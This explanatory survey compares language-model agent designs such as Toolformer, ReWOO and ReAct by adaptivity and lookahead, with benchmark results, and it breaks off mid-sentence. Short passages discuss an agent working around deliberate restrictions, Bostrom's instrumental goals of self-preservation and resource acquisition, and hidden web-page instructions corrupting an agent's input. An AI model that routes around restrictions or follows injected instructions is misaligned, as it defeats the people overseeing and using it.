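# ReAct, Reflexion and tree-search agents compared by adaptivity and lookahead

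## How a language model acts, and three ways to compare agents

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. The model itself only produces text, but when a program connects it to a search engine, a web browser or a code interpreter, it can look up a fact, order a product or repair software. The program returns the result of each action to the model as more text. In the simplest design, the model makes a single tool call and then writes its answer. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", runs the model in a loop of acting, reading the result and choosing the next action. With Reflexion, an agent that fails writes a note on what went wrong and restarts the task with the note in its input. Tree-search agents such as LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) compare several courses of action before choosing one.

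All four designs can run on the same model. They differ in how many approaches the agent will try, what it does after a failure, and how far ahead it looks.

### From text to action

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. The choice usually involves chance, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Some agent designs rely on this to get several candidate actions from one model.

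The prompt is the text the model starts from, which includes instructions, the task and often a few worked examples. The context is everything the model receives as input at a given moment: the prompt plus anything added since. Nothing else carries over from one run to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trained model is a memory-free function, so anything that happened after training has to come in through the input. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier question only because the program around it feeds the conversation in again.

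A language model can act by writing commands in a format that its prompt defines. A program scans the model's output for that format, runs the matching code and pastes the result into the context. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave its model three commands for Wikipedia. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the page with that name, or five similar titles if there is no such page. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, much like Ctrl+F in a browser, and `finish[answer]` ends the task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated set of building blocks. The model can reason at any length before it writes an action, such as "measure a", between angle brackets, and the program answers with an update on the blocks. Developers can also train a model to use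 a command. In one method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model learns to produce a special token when it lacks information, and the program responds by running a search.

In each case the program carries out the action. If a model writes "I have booked the ticket", the program books nothing, because the sentence does not match a command.

Van Duijn and colleagues call this surrounding program the harness, though it is also commonly called the scaffold. It assembles the prompt, reads the model's answers, calls the tools and stores any information needed between calls. The model and scaffold together make up the agent.

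The remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions. The environment is whatever the actions affect: a website, a file system, a simulated kitchen. At any moment it is in some state, and an observation is the part of that state that the agent gets to see. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, an agent at step $t$ receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where

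$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

is the context: every observation and action so far, in order. An attempt is one run at the task from its starting state (papers also speak of a trial or an episode), and the sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is its trajectory.

Yao and colleagues mostly worked with a frozen model, meaning that its internal parameters stayed as training had left them. The function $\pi$ is then the same at every step, and behaviour changes only because $c_t$ changes. A failed search can affect the next action only if the scaffold puts the failure into the context. Doing so allows closed-loop action, which uses each result to choose the next step, whereas open-loop action ignores results until the end. The textbook definition of an agent in van Duijn and colleagues is closed-loop, because it says that an agent acts, observes the effect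 and adapts its policy to the feedback. A program that makes one tool call and stops barely meets this definition.

### Services and agents

Where to draw that line mattered to AI safety before any of these systems existed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform a task for a client with bounded resources and time. He argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

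Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. Deep knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry would improve its translations, but it would still have no use for a plan that reaches beyond the sentence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Drexler accepts the argument for goals of indefinite scope that concern the long-term future. He replies that pursuing such intermediate goals in a bounded task would waste effort, and that developers optimising the system would tend to remove the waste.

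Drexler acknowledges a weakness in the proposal. People will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, so some of the services will be agents. He sees "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and he warns that services coupled together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He therefore suggests that safety researchers try to better understand where combinations of agent architecture and task become dangerous in the way that Bostrom and others feared.

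Anyone who wants to build from bounded services thus needs to know which additions turn a service into something that pursues a goal. Both the task and the architecture matter. An agent that survives every setback and plans ten steps ahead may still stop for good once it has bought a ticket, and on Drexler's account it remains a service. But the architecture matters even when the task is small. A single tool call fails when it meets an obstacle, whereas an agent built to find alternatives will look for a way around any obstacle, including a deliberate restriction, unless something else in its design or training prevents it.

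Everitt and colleagues make a related point about goal-directedness, which they define as the degree to which a model uses its capabilities for a given goal. Theirs is one of several definitions. They suggest that developers could either train for goal-directedness or monitor it as a risk. In their view, more is not always better, because many ethical principles presuppose that an agent pursues its goal only in part. For example, an agent may make money, but not by fraud.

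Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on its language model GPT-2. In a follow-up four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology had diverged far from what he had anticipated. Language models complicate the picture in one respect, because the same model that translates a sentence can also carry out tasks on the web when it runs in a loop with a browser. Whether a system is a service or an agent now depends partly on its scaffold, which a developer can change in an afternoon.

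### Three yardsticks

Variety of means is the number of different routes to the same goal that an agent will try. Counting them takes some judgement. Two search queries with slightly different wording hardly count as two means, a search engine and a phone call clearly do, and many cases fall in between.

Recovery is reaching the goal after an action has failed or after a mistake. It takes more than trying again or observing the failure. In a test by Everitt and colleagues, a model stacks 15 blocks and the tower collapses at a height fixed beforehand; the model may then give up or build again. Building again shows persistence, but whether it leads to recovery depends on what the model does with the second tower. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an agent in a simulated house looks for a pepper shaker at a sink that does not have one. Although the loop is closed and the observations in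 the agent's context show that the shaker is not there, the agent keeps issuing commands that cannot work.

Variety and recovery together make up what the title of this comparison calls adaptivity.

Lookahead means choosing an action based on the predicted results of the actions that would follow it. A list of steps written at the start counts as lookahead only if a prediction about the later steps influenced which first step the agent took.

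Psychologists, as Everitt and colleagues summarise them, count the capacity to evaluate the consequences of actions among the hallmarks of goal-directed behaviour, along with keeping to the goal and ignoring distractions. So the yardsticks are at least related to what people mean by pursuing a goal. They are also separate from one another, as a few simple cases show:

- A program that sends the same request to an overloaded server until it gets an answer recovers from a temporary fault. Its variety of means is one, and a permanent fault defeats it.
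- A courier who picks a random road each morning and goes home if it is closed will have tried every road by the end of the year. He has recovered from nothing.
- A robot that computes the best route over a complete map and then drives it with its sensors off has a great deal of lookahead. One fallen tree ends the trip.
- Somebody in a maze who turns back at each dead end and takes a passage not yet tried will find the way out, if there is one, without predicting anything.

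The maze is easier than many real tasks because the agent can always go back after a wrong turn. Adaptivity can replace lookahead as long as mistakes are minor and reversible, but otherwise the agent may adapt too late to recover.

Counting an agent's retries does not show whether it is making an effort or is stuck. Everitt and colleagues considered counting how often a model measures a block before it commits to an estimate, by analogy with tests of human persistence, but noted that language models sometimes repeat the same output over and over.

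### A train journey on 60 euros

An invented task illustrates all three comparisons. An agent with 60 euros must reach a city two train rides away. For the first leg, it can buy a 10-euro ticket to junction A or a 30-euro ticket to junction B. The only onward ticket costs 70 euros from A and 20 euros from B, but the agent can see each price only at that junction. Tickets are nonrefundable, and the agent can't travel from either junction back to the start or across to the other junction. Two booking tools sell the same tickets, and one is down.

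The route through A costs 80 euros in total, 20 more than the agent has. The route through B costs 50 and leaves 10 over. But when the agent buys its first ticket, it sees a price of 10 euros for A and 30 for B. If it chooses by those prices, it buys the cheaper ticket and arrives at A with 50 euros, where the next fare is 70. If it could go back, the remaining 50 euros would be exactly enough for the route through B. Because the rules forbid going back, the first purchase determines whether the agent can complete the journey.

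The broken booking tool is a different kind of obstacle, because the error message does no harm and the other tool is available. To get past it, an agent must be able to recover from the error and try another means, but it doesn't need lookahead. An agent could easily overcome one of the two obstacles and not the other. It might switch tools at once but then buy the ticket to A, or correctly choose B but keep calling the broken tool.

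The onward prices are hidden, so the agent would need a world model to look ahead. A world model is anything that predicts the state an action would lead to. It could be a simulator of the railway or the language model's own guess about fares, which could be wrong. Alternatively, the agent could fail at A, get a new 60 euros at the starting station and use what it learned on the first trip. Researchers can allow this recovery across attempts, rather than within one, by resetting the task, but a real traveller has to pay for the second trip.

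### Four benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Four benchmarks appear repeatedly in work on these designs.

HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In the version Yao and colleagues used, the agent sees only the question, so it must rely on what the model has learned or find the passages itself.

ALFWorld is a text game set in simulated houses, where the agent types commands to find, clean, heat or move objects. An attempt succeeds if the house ends up in the state the task describes.

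WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million products, and each task is a written request for an item with certain features below a certain price. The agent searches, clicks through pages and buys something, and the score depends on how well the purchase matches the request.

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Each problem consists of the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and its solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests.

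Few of these tasks contain an irreversible choice like junction A. A useless search in HotpotQA wastes one step, an agent in ALFWorld can usually put an object back, and a faulty Python function does no harm while it is being rewritten. The main exception is the purchase in WebShop, which ends the attempt. Good results on the other three are therefore better evidence of adaptivity than of the ability to foresee an irreversible mistake.

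## Single tool calls and plans fixed in advance

Single tool calls and plans fixed in advance are both open-loop designs. A fixed plan can contain many calls, which a program carries out line by line. Such a plan can reach a goal many steps away, but the agent will not change it when a step goes wrong.

### Toolformer and the single call

Early language models were bad at arithmetic and had no access to the current date, although a few lines of code can supply both. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to call a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. They used the model's own predictions to select examples for learning when a call helps, so that people would not have to label thousands of them.

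The method starts from ordinary web text. A prompt with a few worked examples gets the model to propose calls at points where it assigns a high probability to starting one. In a sentence about the Nile, it might propose asking for the river's length just before the text states it. A program runs every proposed call and measures whether the result makes the next few tokens easier to predict. It keeps a call at position $i$ only if

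$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f,$$

where $\tau_f$ is a margin that Schick and colleagues set for each tool. Both terms are values of a prediction loss,

$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p_M(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1}),$$

which is high when the model $M$ gives a low probability to the tokens $x_j$ that actually follow. The symbol $\mathbf{z}$ stands for extra text placed in front. For $L_i^+$, the extra text is the call with its result. $L_i^-$ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. This keeps a call from earning credit for its wording alone, since the question "What is the approximate length of the Nile?" already hints that a length will follow. The weights $w$ shrink to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help almost at once.

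The Nile call scored 2.08, which with natural logarithms means that its result made the next tokens about eight times as likely, on a weighted geometric average. A call that divided 85 by 23 in a text about 85 hospital patients scored −0.02, because the quotient did not appear in the text that followed. The filter is imperfect. A search for "Fast train success" returned an article about a song but still scored 0.92.

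Schick and colleagues inserted the surviving calls and their results into the original texts and trained GPT-J further on the resulting texts. The model could then call a tool in mid-sentence and continue from the result. On one set of statements with a missing fact, it completed 33.8% correctly, against 17.8% for the original GPT-J and 26.8% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It solved 40.4% of a set of simple maths problems, but only 14.8% with its tools switched off, so most of the gain came from the calls.

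The evidence that the model learned *when* to call a tool is weaker. When it always chose the most likely next token, it called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions in one question-answering test. Schick and colleagues therefore made it start a call whenever the marker that opens a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. It then called a tool for every question, and accuracy rose from 19.3% to 26.3%.

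Toolformer could not chain its calls. Some test questions concerned facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. The best approach would have been to get the date from the calendar and then include it in a query to the question-answering system. But the method sampled each training call independently, so the training data had no examples of one call using the output of another. Schick and colleagues also allowed only one call per input, because they worried that the model would get stuck calling tools forever. With this limit, the model could not rephrase a Wikipedia query or open the next result if the search returned the wrong page. Schick and colleagues name this as a likely reason why it trailed GPT-3 on general questions.

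Toolformer has five tools but can use only one in any single attempt. It also has no lookahead. Its filter examines what calls lead to, but only during training and after the tool has returned its result. In use, the model starts a call because similar calls helped in similar training texts.

Van Duijn and colleagues call the present-day version "direct invocation", in which the model writes its command in a structured format such as JSON. More elaborate agents use the same kind of command, but their programs run the model again after each result.

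### ReWOO and the complete plan

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, designed an agent that can chain calls without looking at results in between. The name is short for "reasoning without observation". A model in the role of Planner writes all the steps before any tool runs. Where a step needs a result that does not exist yet, the Planner writes a placeholder such as #E1, with E for evidence. For the question "In which city was the director of *The Third Man* born?", a plan might look like this:

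```
Find the film.                  #E1 = Wikipedia[The Third Man]
Extract the director's name.    #E2 = LLM[Who directed it? Given #E1]
Find the director.              #E3 = Wikipedia[#E2]
Extract the birthplace.         #E4 = LLM[Where was he born? Given #E3]
```

Programs called Workers then run the calls in order and replace each placeholder with the result. Some Workers, like the two marked LLM here, are language models. Finally, a model called the Solver reads the plan and all the evidence and writes the answer. Xu and colleagues found that the Solver did better when they told it to use the evidence "with caution".

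The main advantage is cost. In ReAct, which runs the model again after every result, each run has to read the instructions, the examples and the whole history so far. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt has $F$ tokens, each step adds $m$ tokens, and the task takes $k$ steps. The formulas of Xu and colleagues then simplify to

$$\text{ReAct: } kF + \tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}\,m \qquad\qquad \text{ReWOO: at most about } 2F + km$$

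input tokens. With five steps that is $5F + 10m$ against $2F + 5m$. With twenty steps it is $20F + 190m$ against $2F + 20m$, so the saving grows quickly with the length of the task.

Xu and colleagues compared the two designs on GPT-3.5 and gave both the same tools. They also ran the model without tools, once with a plain question and once with a request to reason step by step, and the table gives the better of those two results. They used GPT-4 to judge whether answers were correct.

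| Benchmark | No tools, % correct | ReAct, % correct | ReWOO, % correct | ReAct, tokens per question | ReWOO, tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 80.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 64.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
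| PhysicsQuestions (school physics) | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 68.0 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |

The savings are large and appear on every benchmark, but the advantage in accuracy is much less certain. Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.4 points, but the accuracies they list give an average gain of about 2.6 points. The gap on the physics benchmark is one question out of 53. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored higher when the answer had to match the reference word for word, 32.2% to 30.4%. On three of the six benchmarks, the model did best with no tools at all, so these tests provide little evidence of how well either design acts.

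To find out why ReAct gained nothing from seeing its results, Xu and colleagues read 100 failed HotpotQA attempts from each design. ReAct often responded to an unhelpful result by switching back and forth between two tools, and in 18 of its failures it reached GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens, which ReWOO never did. Current models accept far longer inputs, so part of ReWOO's advantage has probably disappeared. ReWOO tended to fail when a reasonable-looking plan rested on a wrong expectation. One plan was to search Wikipedia for a person and then extract the person's age from the page, but the page did not give it.

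*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly, with newer models, that ignoring results hurts performance. It compares agents that choose one action at a time with agents that choose up to five at once and see no results until the whole batch has run. The models included GPT-5.5 and several from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Choosing in batches cut token use to between 38% and 57% of what one-at-a-time agents used, but the average score fell from 88.8 to 83.6 on ALFWorld and from 66.9 to 56.6 on EB-Habitat, a household simulation in which the agent works from images. In one case an agent tried to put a glass cup into an oven, learned too late that the oven door was shut, and went on to switch the oven on. Errors like this compound because the agent chooses each later action assuming that the earlier ones will work. Searching Wikipedia doesn't change its contents, which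 may be why ignoring results did less harm to ReWOO on question answering.

### Looking ahead without feedback

ReWOO has something close to lookahead, but it has no way to recover because no result ever reaches the Planner. In the film example, the first step opens the page on *The Third Man* only because that page will probably give the director's name, which the later steps use. A prediction about later steps therefore shaped the first one. ReWOO doesn't guarantee this, however, because the model writes the plan from top to bottom and the program runs the first version without comparing it to another.

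In the train journey from the previous section, the agent's 60 euros cover the route through junction B but not the one through A, and one of its two booking tools is down. An agent with a single call cannot finish the journey. At best it buys the ticket to B and stops with 30 euros left. If the traveller then asks it for the onward ticket, the traveller is prompting the next call, which a loop would otherwise do.

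A fixed plan can succeed if the model has a roughly correct idea of the onward fares, because it can then add up the cost of both routes and plan to go through B. But if the plan names the broken booking tool, both bookings fail, and the agent is still at the starting station with 60 euros, having never called the working tool.

The planner could guard against this by writing each booking twice, once for each tool. That works if exactly one tool is down, but if both are running, the agent would buy two tickets to B for 60 euros and have nothing left for the second train. An unconditional plan that includes alternatives has to carry out all of them, whether or not they are still needed. Xu and colleagues ran into the same problem with an ALFWorld task, "put some vase in safe". The room has 26 other places where a vase might be. A planner that has seen none of them has to list every one, while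 an agent that looks as it goes can stop at the first vase.

A plan may also contain conditions, such as "if this tool returns an error, use the other". These solve the booking problem with little extra work and let the agent respond to feedback, but only for failures that the plan covers.

Zhu and colleagues went further and had the model write down what it expected to happen after most of its planned actions. A program compared each expectation with the actual observation and discarded the rest of the batch if the two differed. The agents then scored about as well as those that chose one action at a time, and used 29% to 35% fewer tokens. But they point out that a correct expectation does not prevent an irreversible mistake. An agent that buys the ticket to A and correctly expects to arrive with 50 euros is still stranded there.

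### Where developers still use them

Single tool calls still suit tasks that need one fact or one action, and complete plans are also still in use. NVIDIA includes a ReWOO agent in its developer software, and its undated documentation page *ReWOO Agent* gives lower token use as a main reason. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends planning first when the task is well defined, the tools are known and cost matters, and recommends ReAct when each result determines the next step.

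Many systems called "plan-and-execute" are less rigid than ReWOO. The version in the handbook makes a new plan when execution fails. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes another common arrangement, in which a planner passes its plan to a ReAct agent that is not forced to follow it. The label alone therefore does not show whether an agent can recover from a failure.

The other reason for a fixed plan is predictability. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure designs, treats rigidity as a defect when the plan is flawed and the agent cannot replan, but as an advantage for security. For example, hidden instructions in a web page cannot add a step to a plan that the model finished before reading the page, though they can still corrupt the text that a later step receives.

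Predictability seems to matter more than cost to companies that use agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows, citing controllability and reliability. Several said that running the model cost little compared with the experts whose work it supported. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order, though it has freedom within each task. In the survey, 47% of deployed agents ran for fewer than five steps before a person stepped in.

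The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and models have improved considerably since. Unlike ReWOO's plans, these workflows were written by people. The developers looked ahead when they chose the sequence, and the employee who checks the result does much of the recovery.

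## ReAct: acting, observing and choosing again

ReAct lets the model see each result before it chooses the next action, whereas a fixed plan can respond only to the failures its writer anticipated. Yao and colleagues credit Inner Monologue, a robot-control system from the same year, as the first closed-loop system they knew of. They added written reasoning between the actions.

### Thoughts as actions

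Yao and colleagues call a piece of written reasoning a thought, and they treat it as one more kind of action. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of commands that the environment accepts and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all texts, the agent chooses from

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}.$$

Commands and thoughts change the context in different ways:

$$\text{command: } c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \text{thought: } c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

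A command acts on the environment and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, whereas a thought only adds to the context and returns no new information. A thought can still affect what the agent does next, because the policy $\pi$ depends on the context, which now includes the thought. A useful thought might divide the task into parts, pick out the relevant sentence in a search result, or record which parts are done.

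The program itself is short:

```
context = examples + task
repeat until the agent finishes or runs out of steps:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output is a command:
        run it and add the observation to context
```

Yao and colleagues used Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and taught it the format through solved tasks in the prompt. People wrote these examples by doing the tasks themselves and typing out their thoughts as they worked. There were six examples for HotpotQA, three for FEVER (a benchmark of claims that Wikipedia may support, refute or leave open), two for each type of ALFWorld game and one for WebShop. On HotpotQA and FEVER, the model alternated between thoughts and commands. ALFWorld and WebShop tasks can take many more actions, so there the model chose when to write a thought.

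### Cleaning a knife

In one ALFWorld game, the agent must put a clean knife on a countertop. In its first thought, the ReAct agent divides the task into finding a knife, cleaning it at the sink and putting it on the countertop. In its second thought, it lists likely places for a knife and proposes to check them one by one. It goes to six cabinets, three drawers and a countertop before it sees a knife on a second countertop. It writes that it has found a knife and needs to take it, then takes it. Next it writes that it needs the sink, and it continues this way until the task is complete.

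The same model without thoughts finds the knife sooner, in the second place it looks. It then carries the knife to another countertop and tries to clean it with the sink from there. The game replies "Nothing happens." The agent walks to a third countertop and tries to pick up a second knife, returns to where it found the first knife and tries to pick that up again, then goes back and repeats the cleaning command. None of this works, and the agent keeps cycling through the same six commands. Its context contains every failure, so a closed loop is not enough for recovery.

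The successful run doesn't show recovery either, because none of its commands fail. The thoughts seem to have kept the agent from making the mistake, but they didn't make its search thorough. It walked past all six closed cabinets and drawers without opening them.

### Results in 2022

Current models are far stronger than PaLM-540B, so its scores are out of date, but the comparisons still separate the effect of acting from the effect of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference for HotpotQA, and the percentage of claims that the model classified correctly for FEVER.

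| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without acting | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Most common answer from 21 samples of reasoning | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct first, then the 21 samples | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The 21 samples first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. Adding actions to reasoning raised the FEVER score by 4.6 points but lowered the HotpotQA score by 2. Yao and colleagues attribute the FEVER gain to the small differences between true and false claims, which make it important to look up the exact facts. Specialised systems trained on these benchmarks scored far higher than any of the prompts, with 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

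Combining ReAct with a majority vote over 21 sampled answers worked best. In one combination, the program switched to the vote when ReAct had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, it switched to ReAct when no answer appeared in at least half of the samples. This gives the agent a second method, but a rule in the program, rather than the model, determines when to switch.

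The gains were larger on ALFWorld. Yao and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on 134 games. The best version with thoughts solved 71% of them, and the best without thoughts solved 45%. ReAct did better in all six paired comparisons, with an average relative gain of 62%. But its success rate ranged from 48% to 71% across versions that differed only in the choice and order of examples.

The content of the thoughts seemed to matter too. To imitate Inner Monologue, Yao and colleagues rewrote the examples so that thoughts stated only the overall goal and the current part of the task. Average success fell from 57% to 48%. In the knife game, this version put the dirty knife on the countertop and then kept repeating the command to put it there.

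On WebShop, adding thoughts raised the share of fully correct purchases from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for human experts, who looked at more products and rewrote their searches more often. One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips under 50 dollars. Without thoughts, the agent opened the first result, 100 packs of strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, and bought it. The ReAct agent compared three results in a thought, opened the most promising one and bought exactly what was requested. In its last thought before buying, however, it wrongly named the pack of six, then selected the pack of sixteen, which makes it doubtful how closely its actions followed its thoughts.

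### How the loop failed

Yao and colleagues labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts from ReAct by hand, and the same number of each from reasoning without acting, to understand the errors. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without acting and none of ReAct's. Looking things up evidently kept the agent closer to the facts.

Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of failures when the model reasoned without acting. These errors include runs in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that the repetition came from always choosing the most likely next token, but they left alternatives to future work. Another 23% of failures followed searches that returned nothing useful. In most of the rest, the answer was right but worded differently from the reference.

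One agent was given the names of nine performers from the musical *Hairspray* and had to find the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. It planned to search for all nine and began with the first, though the page on the musical would have been a better place to start. On FEVER, another agent had to check whether Soyuz was part of the American space program. Its first search led to a page about the word "Soyuz", and its second, for the American program, returned text that did not mention Soyuz. It then answered that there was not enough information, without trying a search for the spacecraft that would probably have settled the question.

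### Do the thoughts matter?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that ReAct owes its success to something much less interesting than reasoning. They started from the ALFWorld prompts and code of Yao and colleagues and changed the examples in one respect at a time:

- They moved all the thoughts in an example into one block before the first action.
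- They replaced the thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- They inserted two invalid commands, each with the reply "Nothing happens."
- They renamed 36 objects and places in the examples, such as "microwave" to "oven", while the game kept the old names.
- They took one or both examples from a different type of task, for instance cooling an object when the agent had to clean one.

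The table gives the percentage of games solved. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed commands added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
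| Objects and places renamed | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues think that the model imitates examples that closely resemble the task, and that someone has to write such examples for every type of task. They conclude that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts explains the results.

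The last row is their strongest evidence, but missing commands explain part of the collapse. The original prompt doesn't list the commands, so the model can learn them only from the examples. A model that has to heat an egg but has seen only examples of moving objects has to guess how to operate the microwave. This cannot explain the whole collapse, because GPT-3.5 Instruct also did badly in two tests where the examples contained the necessary commands. With examples of putting one object somewhere, its success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the task was to put two objects somewhere. With examples of heating an object and then putting it somewhere, it solved none of the tasks that only required putting an object somewhere.

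The case against the thoughts is weaker. Three of the models did about as well or better with placebo thoughts, but Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four with ReAct, fell from 56.6% to 30%. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a peer-reviewed version by the same researchers, added agents that act without any thoughts. It reports that a version of GPT-4 solved 70% of games without thoughts and 26.7% with them. Claude 3 Opus solved 43.3% without thoughts and 56.6% with them, though a gap of that size could be chance with 60 games.

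Bhambri and colleagues' other new results are hard to interpret. On WebShop, no model scored above 8% with any prompt, whereas PaLM-540B had reached 40%. They suggest that their randomly chosen requests resembled the example less. That seems unlikely to explain the gap, because Yao and colleagues had used a single example, buying a deodorant, and tested it on 500 different requests. GPT-4o solved no ALFWorld games under any condition, probably because the model and the set-up were mismatched.

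Both versions report that thoughts often failed to lead to sensible actions. The next command after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In all of these experiments, the agent received the result of each command before choosing the next, even when every thought came at the start. The objection therefore applies to the thoughts and the examples, not to the value of observing results. One variation suggests a way to improve recovery from failed commands. The original examples contained no failed commands, so they didn't show the model what to do after one. Adding two failures to each example raised the scores of all three GPT models, although nobody measured how often the agents recovered from their own failures.

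### From examples to training

Neither study by Verma's group tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they answer. Current agents also rarely depend on closely matched examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls ReAct the dominant way of prompting agents that use tools, and its typical prompt lists the tools, the format and a few rules, such as never guessing. *DeReAct* (2026), which uses ReAct as a baseline for a more elaborate design, applies one prompt of general rules to both GAIA, a test of general assistants, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. These benchmarks are so different that no example could closely resemble the tasks in both, so this part of the objection no longer applies.

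Models now learn through training what they once learned from examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues took a first step toward this in 2022. When they prompted smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA. After they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct was the best, and the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods.

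In that method the model imitates finished trajectories. Newer methods add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) describes ReTool as starting with 2,000 worked maths problems and continuing with reinforcement learning. The model writes Python code while reasoning, a program runs it, and the output goes back into the context. This is still the loop of Yao and colleagues, with code in place of `search` and `lookup`.

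*Tool-R1* (2025) also uses Python code as the action. It rewards each attempt by its outcome and gives every token in the attempt the same credit. If an agent makes a failed call, finds another way and succeeds, training reinforces the entire sequence, so nobody has to write an example of recovery. Training also reinforces useless steps that happen to precede a success.

More training doesn't always produce a longer loop of actions and observations. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning improved accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver reaches a target number by arithmetic. It raised the average number of working tool calls from below one to about one per attempt, which is closer to Toolformer than to ReAct.

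The objection about resemblance may still apply to the training data. According to *MATCH* (2026), models that learn tool use by imitation generalise poorly to unseen tools and unfamiliar types of input. Verma and colleagues made much the same complaint about prompts. *MATCH* presents learning from the results of tool calls as the remedy. That claim is plausible, but it also motivates the paper's own method, and tests on tools unlike any in the training data would be better evidence.

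The format of the commands has also changed. In ReAct they were free text, which the program had to recognise. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trains models to write each call as a structured record containing the tool's name and arguments. For two outside benchmarks, it uses the format each model's developer built in.

The thoughts have changed most. A reasoning model produces much of its reasoning in a separate channel, and the scaffold may delete this before the next step. *Think or Remember* (2026) compares agents that keep this native reasoning with agents that drop it. Visible thoughts of the ReAct kind normally stayed in the context either way. When a scaffold drops a piece of native reasoning $r_t$, the reasoning influences the action $a_t$, but the next context is only

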